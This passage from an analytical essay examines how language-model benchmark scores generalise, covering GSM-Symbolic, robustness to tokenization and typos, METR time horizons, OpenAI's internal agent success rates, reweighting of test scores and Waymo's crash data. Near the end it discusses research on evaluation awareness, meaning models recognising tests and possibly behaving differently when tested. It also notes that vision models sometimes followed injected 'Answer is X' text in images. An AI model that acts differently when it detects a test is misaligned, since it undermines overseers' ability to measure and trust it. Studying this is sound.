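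The irrelevant remarks are the best evidence for this view, since they lowered even o1-preview's score by almost 19 points. But nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model may subtract the small kiwis because it has guessed wrongly what it is being asked. o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, also stayed above 92% on every other version, including the ones with extra clauses, and that is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason.

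The statistical evidence is also weak for the versions that change only names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. Gemma 2 27B scored 92.0% on the originals and averaged 88.3% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points from set to set. The original score is 1.4 standard deviations above the average, which is unremarkable for one set of 100 questions. Their test divides the standard deviation by √50, so the same difference becomes about 10 standard errors.

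In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not statistically significant under the assumptions in a critique by Ivanova and colleagues. They reply that the critique treats each answer as a weighted coin flip, whereas someone who truly understood a grade-school problem would get it right almost every time.

Some of the published scores also look wrong. In five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the paper lists the same average and standard deviation for both models on the altered questions. One of these pairs is Gemma 7B, where the base model's accuracy apparently halved, from 50.0% to 25.6%.

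### Larger numbers in the new versions

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models, all with 27 billion parameters or fewer. This time the base version of Gemma 7B went from 48.0% to 47.7%.

For each model, they fitted a logistic regression in which the log odds of a right answer depend on the template and on whether the question is an original or a new version. They included the template because all versions of a problem share much of their difficulty. To judge significance, they refitted the regression on 2,000 randomly redrawn sets of templates.

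Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, all for the worse. With 20 tests, though, one or two false alarms are likely. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the new versions, the average change was −5.3 points, and a test with 100 originals can easily miss a fall of that size. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a right answer on the new versions runs from 0.14 to 1.81 times the odds on the originals. But the agreement between 19 models is weak evidence of an effect, because all were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easy versions of their problems, every model would have done better on them.

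The originals were easier in one respect, because they contained smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the two distributions of numbers and found a clear shift, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. At the value where the distributions differ most, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Długosz and colleagues then added a measure of number size to the regression, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits in the question. Making one number ten times as large adds 1 to this sum, and for Phi-2 each increase of 1 multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76.

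When the regression controlled for number size, four of the eight falls were no longer significant. Długosz and colleagues say that the large-number effect accounts for these cases, which slightly overstates the evidence. In all four, the estimated odds of a correct answer on the new versions were still 0.49 to 0.66 times those on the originals, and for Gemma 2B the control raised the estimate only from 0.42 to 0.49. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the fall, but 100 originals are too few to establish how much.

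Other changes to the prompt also removed or nearly removed the gap. When the researchers asked for a short Python program instead of a worked answer, Phi-2 scored slightly higher on the new versions than on the originals (66.6% against 63.0%), so its difficulty seems to have been with arithmetic. Laying out the worked examples under headings reduced the fall from 6.9 points to 0.3 for Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

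An altered test is a new distribution of questions, and it may differ from the original in ways its designers did not intend. The GSM-Symbolic templates kept the subject and solution steps of the original questions. They deliberately changed the names and numbers, but also accidentally changed the typical size of the numbers. Any of these changes could lower a model's score, and the change in number size could do so even if the model had never seen the original questions.

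### What larger models of the same family lose

Among finished models, comparisons within one family come closest to isolating the effect of size. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that, on questions with new names and numbers, Gemma 2 lost 7.9 points at 9 billion parameters and 3.7 at 27 billion. But when Długosz and colleagues reran these models, the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions lost 0.2, 3.4 and 2.4 points. None of these losses was significant, so the rerun gives no evidence of a trend in either direction.

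A tokenizer normally splits a given text into word fragments in one fixed way, but many other splits are possible, so "time" could reach the model as "ti" and "me". In a July 2026 study, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi tested three sizes of Qwen3 on questions in several languages, using randomly chosen splits that left the visible text unchanged. The tests included MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MLQA, which asks questions about short passages.

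| Test and parameters | Score with usual split | Loss as a share of the score | Loss in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, 4 billion | 44.3 | 21.1% | 9.3 | 1.17 |
| MGSM, 8 billion | 45.9 | 19.9% | 9.2 | 1.17 |
| MGSM, 14 billion | 45.3 | 16.2% | 7.3 | 1.13 |
| MLQA, 4 billion | 47.6 | 14.6% | 7.0 | 1.13 |
| MLQA, 8 billion | 58.1 | 12.0% | 7.0 | 1.17 |
| MLQA, 14 billion | 65.3 | 10.8% | 7.1 | 1.20 |

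The last two columns follow from the first two if the gap between each score and 100 counts as error. They are approximate because the scores are averages over languages.

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that robustness increases with scale. For the mathematics problems this is right by any measure. On MLQA, however, the loss is about 7 points at every size. It shrinks only as a share of a rising score, while the relative gap in error rates grows. On two multiple-choice tests, the absolute loss fell by about one point between 8 and 14 billion parameters. (The 4-billion model often failed to follow the instructions on those, so its results mean little.)

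In *Decoding-Level Taboo* (August 2026), Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues left the questions unchanged and interfered with a model's answers. Whenever the model was about to begin a new word, their program blocked its first choice and made it continue with its second. They took the GSM8K problems that the model normally solves and counted how many it could still solve.

This share generally rose with model size, though the comparison across sizes used only 100 problems per model. It also depended heavily on later training. The share was 8% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for the instruction-tuned version. The method works only where an answer can be expressed in more than one way. On multiple-choice questions, it can block the letter the model would otherwise give as its answer. On a programming test, where a word such as "return" has no synonym, nearly every model's score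 dropped to zero.

The evidence from ordinary typing errors and formatting is more mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied changes that preserve the meaning to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The changes introduced typos or odd spacing, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. For each type of change, the table gives the loss in percentage points under the most damaging variant, averaged over the benchmarks. The figures are from the paper's October 2026 version.

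| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

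Romanou and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the assumption that scale solves the problem. Within both open families, though, the losses from typos and spacing shrink steadily with size, and Llama's losses from padding and added context more than halve. The losses still remain well above zero. The two commercial models come from other companies, so their results can't extend the trend. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and would probably have done better at a higher setting.

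These changes also affect rankings. A single type of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases in which only two neighbours swapped places, which lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, extra spaces around punctuation and split words left an average correlation of about 0.9. Quotation marks and blank lines reordered the models substantially, lowering the average to about 0.65.

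Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in how much the wording matters. If both average 80% over all versions, one might get 80% of the questions right in every version and the rest wrong in all of them, while the other gets each question right in 80% of its versions. Romanou and colleagues split the total variation in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up roughly half of the total in most open models, large and small, and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares include randomness in the answers.

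### Altered images

For models that answer questions about images, size seems to help less. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA families on images that they had shifted, rotated, rescaled or covered with text. Larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive to these changes as smaller ones. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models draw sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers.

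The main measure is the flip rate, the share of altered images for which the model's answer changes. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered 61.7% of one benchmark's questions correctly. Its flip rate was 6.2% for shifted images and 12.2% for rotated ones, and at least one alteration changed its answer for 37.6% of the images.

The most disruptive alteration was a box with a message such as "Answer is X", where X was an option the model had not chosen. It flipped 19.2% of answers, while a box of random characters flipped 6.4% and an empty box 4.3%. Most of the effect therefore came from the content of the message, which the model sometimes followed. This alteration arguably changes the question, since the message adds a claim about the answer.

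A flip can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. Shifting the images turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy hardly changed. The messages corrected more answers than they made wrong, 881 to 685, because some of them named the right option. A larger model can therefore have a high flip rate but almost no gap in accuracy between the original and altered images. The flip rate is the relevant measure for anyone who needs the same answer to the same picture every time.

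### Scores near the ceiling

A strong model can seem unaffected by an alteration just because the questions are easy for it. If a shift halves the odds of a right answer, as in the earlier example, accuracy falls by far fewer points when it starts at 99% than when it starts at 80%, although the shift is equally severe in both cases.

Harder versions can bring the gap back. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both answered 95.0% of the original GSM-Symbolic questions correctly. New names and numbers cost them 3.3 and 0.1 points. With two added clauses, the losses were 22.6 and 7.0 points, so equal scores on the originals had hidden a large difference. (The extra clauses also call for more reasoning, so not all of this is sensitivity to superficial changes.)

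Weak models show the opposite effect, because a model that starts with a low score has few points to lose. The irrelevant remarks lowered Gemma 2's score by about 30 points with 2 billion parameters, 65 with 9 billion and 62 with 27 billion. Someone who tested only the two smaller models would conclude that size makes the problem much worse. The error rate with the remarks, as a multiple of the error rate on the original questions, rose with each increase in size, from 1.6 to 6.0 to 8.8.

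Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, reopened the gap for much stronger models. They used language models to rewrite the story of each problem while keeping its calculations and answer, so that a plague infecting a town might become a rumour spreading through it. They applied this to GSM8K, to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, an older collection of altered GSM8K problems. The results, from May 2026, are averages over 14 models and settings:

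| Alteration | Average loss of accuracy compared with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 points |
| New story | 4.0 points |
| New names, numbers and story | 8.3 points |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 points |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 points |

Each combination lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the drops its parts cause separately. The paper's figures imply an original accuracy of about 97%, so a loss of 8.3 points nearly quadruples the error rate.

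Part of this loss comes from how Singh and colleagues selected the questions. They gave every rewritten problem to three reference models, including GPT-4o, and kept it if the models disagreed or if its similarity to the original lay in a middle range. Problems on which the reference models disagree tend to be hard, so this step would lower scores even if rewriting did no harm. With the strictest filter, which removes every problem on which the three agreed, the average loss rises to about 28% of the original accuracy. The selection of photographs for ImageNet-A introduced the same kind of bias.

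Memorisation probably contributes too. Human reviewers found some faulty rewrites where changed numbers made the original answer wrong, yet models still gave that answer. Singh and colleagues also rewrote problems from three benchmarks outside mathematics. The average loss was about 5% on one from 2022, negligible on one from 2024, and zero on one from November 2025. This fits with older questions being more familiar from training, but the three benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the evidence is inconclusive.

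### Newer models and more reasoning

Singh and colleagues' results also make it possible to separate the effect of size from the effects of model generation and how much the model reasons before answering. The table gives losses in percentage points compared with GSM8K. Minimal and medium are reasoning settings.

| Model | New names and numbers | New names, numbers and story | GSM-Plus with a new story |
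|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.5 | 7.3 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 1.7 | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5, medium | 1.3 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal | 2.2 | 11.3 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 5.2 | 11.8 | 18.4 |

The larger model in a family has at best a small advantage. GPT-4.1 lost more than GPT-4.1 mini on two of the three tests, while the Gemini models improved slightly with size on the two harder ones. More reasoning helped GPT-5 but not GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also lost more than GPT-5 at both reasoning settings, so a newer model doesn't guarantee smaller gaps.

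Romanou and colleagues also found that reasoning does little to improve robustness. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy rose, but the average drop in accuracy caused by typos, missing words and extra spaces shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

The newest model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested it on CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts the output of a short Python function. For 684 functions, they compared accuracy on the benchmark's own input with accuracy on ten new inputs, and they define the drop as the difference in percentage points.

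| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions with all ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2's score fell 19.5 points, and its error rate rose about 23-fold. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model from the same company, scored almost the same as before. Scores for the 11 open models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, changed by −2.9 to +1.1 points, with no clear trend by size.

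GPT-5.2 got all ten new inputs right for 56% of the functions. If its mistakes had been spread randomly, the figure would have been only about 10%, so they were concentrated in particular functions.

The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions to track variable types and watch for errors in the program, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap vanished because the score on the original inputs fell by 23 points. With the published prompt, rewriting the code without changing what it does also lowered the model's score to 76%, as did renaming the variables. Its accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every condition except the published questions with the published prompt.

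The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 had learned those questions in that form, though Spiess and colleagues did not test this. They suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed model and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. They also used each company's default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more for inputs that make the function crash. With the published prompt, which doesn't mention crashes, GPT-5.2 named the right type of error in 15% of cases. Adding one sentence and one example about errors raised this to 81%.

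## Results by kind of task in real use

Companies that use AI systems for their own work can record how often the systems succeed, without a benchmark, but that success rate is still an average over a particular mix of tasks. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* covers the company's coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

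### Success rates inside OpenAI

The rates differ greatly by kind of task. Three of the rates below are from OpenAI's summary. The other two, for technical questions and for building environments, are from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Share completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
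| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

If a team only monitored training runs and wrote serving code, agents would complete about 68% of its tasks when 80% were monitoring (0.8 × 79 + 0.2 × 25), and about 36% when 80% were serving code. The rate would equal the headline figure of 46% if 39% of the tasks were monitoring. This is only an illustration, because the headline figure also covers other kinds of work, and the rates by kind may include tasks shorter or longer than two to four hours.

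A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the average without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. At the rates in the table, moving 21% of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the average by about 11 points, half of the reported rise. Changes in the mix could also hide improvement, since researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

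Agents also succeeded more often on longer tasks (four to eight hours), with their success rate rising from 13% in March to 35% in October. The absolute gap in success rate between shorter and longer tasks hardly changed, going from 10 points to 11, and the ratio of the failure rate on longer tasks to that on shorter ones rose from 1.13 to 1.20. But the odds of success grew 3.6-fold on longer tasks and 2.9-fold on shorter ones, so by that measure the gap narrowed. These figures compare newer models with older ones, so they do not isolate the effect of size.

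Broad categories hide much of the variation between tasks, so they understate how much the mix of tasks can affect the average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure. Changing the mix of these three could move the average by at most 26 points, but the rates for two narrower categories, monitoring and serving code, are 54 points apart.

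The success rates also depend on what counts as success. According to TechRadar, work that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, which may be easier or harder than the rest of the researchers' work.

### Mathematics as a case of convergence

Mathematics provides the strongest recent evidence that better models become less sensitive to the choice of questions. FrontierMath has 300 problems, which range from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge even Fields Medallists (Epoch AI, *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*). The best score for 2025 was 40.7% (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*), and by September 2026 models had reached 94% (Benjamin Todd, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, October 2026).

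A score that high limits how much the mix of problems can matter. If a user's problems are of the same kinds as the benchmark's, and no kind is more than twice as common as it is there, the user's error rate is at most twice the benchmark's, or 12%. The same reasoning gives no limit for the 2025 score, because twice its 59.3% error rate is more than 100%. The absolute gap in error rate between any two such mixes therefore has to be small by now, although one rate could still be several times the other.

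This argument covers only the kinds of problem that FrontierMath contains. An older post, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, points out that the benchmark's answers have to be integers or other easily described expressions, to make grading easy. It argues that such problems usually require different skills from proof-based competitions or a mathematician's job.

Models have since made rapid progress on research mathematics too. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After an upgrade, they began answering long-standing questions one after another, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

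So the skills that FrontierMath measures seem to have carried over to research, or to have improved along with the skills that research needs. These figures don't show how large the remaining gap is. Mathematicians choose which problems to give a model and which results to publish, so a count of papers doesn't measure how often models succeed.

Other sciences showed a wide gap more recently. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on FrontierScience, a benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology. The model scored 77% on the Olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks, which it failed 3.3 times as often. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, as they seem to have done in mathematics.

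Mathematics may be unusual partly because a computer can check many of its answers. Developers can then train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

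### How long a task models can do, by domain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts success half the time. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

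The curve is the one from item response theory, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. For a model with horizon h and a task of length t,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

On METR's software and research tasks, β averages roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

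GPT-5's success can vary a lot among tasks of the same length. Its time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An examiner could therefore pick tasks of about two hours on which GPT-5 scores 100%, or others on which it scores zero.

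METR (2026) saw the effect of task choice when it revised its own test. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and it changed the description or time estimate of 53 others. It also changed the software for running the tests, but this made much less difference than the changes to the tasks. The table gives the horizons, in minutes, of the seven models with published estimates under both versions.

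| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the two versions share most of their tasks, so some agreement is expected. The gaps between models changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 in the old version and 59 times in the new one. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, which were very wide.

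The tasks above all involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons across more domains, using nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

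If two horizons grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant, like the ratio of errors in Gans's coverage model, but the gap in success rates changes. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, β is 0.6 for both, and both horizons then double eight times.

| Task | Success, software / computer use | Absolute gap | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
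| 10 minutes, before | 88.0% / 19.9% | 68 points | 6.7 |
| 10 minutes, after | 99.9% / 96.8% | 3 points | 29 |
| 10 hours, before | 17.5% / 0.7% | 17 points | 1.2 |
| 10 hours, after | 96.3% / 46.6% | 50 points | 14 |

The same progress nearly closes the absolute gap between the two domains on ten-minute tasks but triples it on ten-hour tasks. The relative gap grows on both. Whether the domains appear to converge therefore depends on the length of the tasks in the test.

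The computer-use estimate is uncertain because it relies mainly on a single benchmark, OSWorld, and on an assumed value of β. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix. According to Epoch AI, the best OSWorld score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% by the end of 2025. Even so, in a January note published by METR (2026), a main author of the original research still described horizons as differing between domains by orders of magnitude. The note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

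METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving at the earlier pace on some capabilities, but were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. One such task was to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

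These results fit the idea that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check. But two tasks are a small sample, and a usefulness score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals by human experts would have passed.

### Benchmark horizons and company work

Horizons also seem to be much shorter for real work than for benchmarks in the same field. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate the length of task that agents inside each company complete 80% of the time. It was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

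OpenAI's published rates lead to a similar estimate. They are 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's type fitted to these rates reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is well below the task lengths used in the fit, so the agreement with Naam's adjusted figure may be partly luck.

A gap of 33 or 41 times overstates the difference in what the agents can do, because the two sets of times probably refer to different kinds of workers. METR's experts are new to each task. An employee who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, according to the estimate Naam cites. If the companies' estimates are for such an employee, a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to three or four times. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured directly on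 these models.

Some gap would still be likely, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. According to METR's January note, benchmark builders also mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, so scores on those tasks should rise quickly.

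Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would imply. The long-tail account predicts that the relative gap will grow if real work contains more rare difficulties than benchmarks do. But the horizon's growth could also have been slower because researchers gave their agents harder tasks of the same length over time, which is the problem OpenAI warned about.

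### Reweighting a test score

The two averages for the team at OpenAI are examples of importance weighting. Reweighting a score in this way makes it less precise.

Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If a test has 1,000 questions, 900 common and 100 rare, reweighting it to a 50/50 mix gives each common question a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rare one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. The reweighted score is about as precise as a plain average over 360 questions drawn from the new mix.

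The formula assumes that answers to every kind of question vary equally. If a system gets 95% of common questions and 60% of rare ones right, its answers to rare questions vary more, and the real precision is closer to that of 280 questions. Precision falls steeply as the test includes fewer rare questions. With only 10 in 1,000, the same reweighting leaves an effective sample size of about 40. An evaluator who knows in advance that rare questions will matter can get a more precise estimate by writing more of them.

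Reweighting test results can't correct for a kind of task that the test leaves out. Suppose that kind makes up 10% of use, and the system succeeds on 90% of everything else. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 81% to 91%, and adding questions of the other kinds would not narrow the range. Such omissions are common. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it compared hardly cover their main skills. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects OpenAI's next models to gain new capabilities that the company can't yet name and may not be testing for.

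Weighting sometimes makes no difference. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. By the covariance formula, weighting jobs by price instead of equally should then leave the success rate about the same. Measuring which features of a task matter could therefore keep an evaluator from spending a lot of effort matching the wrong one.

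Weighting also works only if the system fails as often on each kind of task in use as it does on the test. This isn't true for messy work, because a category such as "serving code" may contain tidy exercises on a benchmark but tangled old software at a company.

The assumption would also fail if a model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examined 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use, and the probes generally worked better on larger models. This is moderate evidence that larger open models represent the difference more clearly. It is much weaker evidence that this affects test scores, because a model can contain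 information that it doesn't act on. The probes may also have picked up differences in format between the two sets of prompts, and 15 models from four families are a small sample. Free Press Journal reports Pachocki's forecast that models will become more aware of when developers are testing them. If recognising a test did change how often a model fails, the effect would be part of the per-item error, and no weighting of the items could remove it.

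### Driverless cars and the roads they use

Measuring rare failures requires much more evidence. METR estimated in a January note that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A system that passed 300 randomly chosen tasks without a mistake could still fail about 1% of the time. Driverless cars are one of the few uses of AI with enough recorded experience to measure much rarer failures.

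Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). A fair comparison has to account for where the cars drive, because crash rates vary from street to street and the taxis drive on a different mix of streets from other drivers.

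*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct for this using Waymo's data. The method divides a county into small areas, calculates the human crash rate in each from police reports and traffic data, and averages these rates, weighting each area by the miles Waymo's cars drove there. This is importance weighting again, applied to the human crash rates so that they reflect the same mix of places as Waymo's driving.

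In San Francisco, the correction raised the human crash rates by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity, because Waymo drove more in areas where people crash more often. The correction accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. If the matched human rate is 47% above the unmatched one, a taxi fleet with 82% fewer crashes than the matched rate would still have 74% fewer than the unmatched one.

This case concerns exposure, meaning where and how much the cars drive. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, so it can't show what a larger driving model would do. The 82% also doesn't apply to roads outside the mix. If a fleet has never driven on icy mountain roads, for example, there is no data from those roads to reweight.

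A system can perform well on average and still have a serious problem in a rare situation, as Waymo's driverless cars did on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

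Construction closures make up a tiny share of all miles, so even frequent mistakes there would hardly change an average over 270 million miles. A car that enters a closed road without hitting anything also isn't counted as an injury crash. Regulators can therefore accept the 82% figure and still conclude that the cars should not be on freeways.

While freeway driving is paused, Waymo's new figures will cover only city streets. A week after the ban, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week there. People have fewer injury crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a fair comparison for this period must also exclude freeway miles from the human record. The miles Waymo adds during the pause provide no new evidence about how its cars handle a freeway closure.
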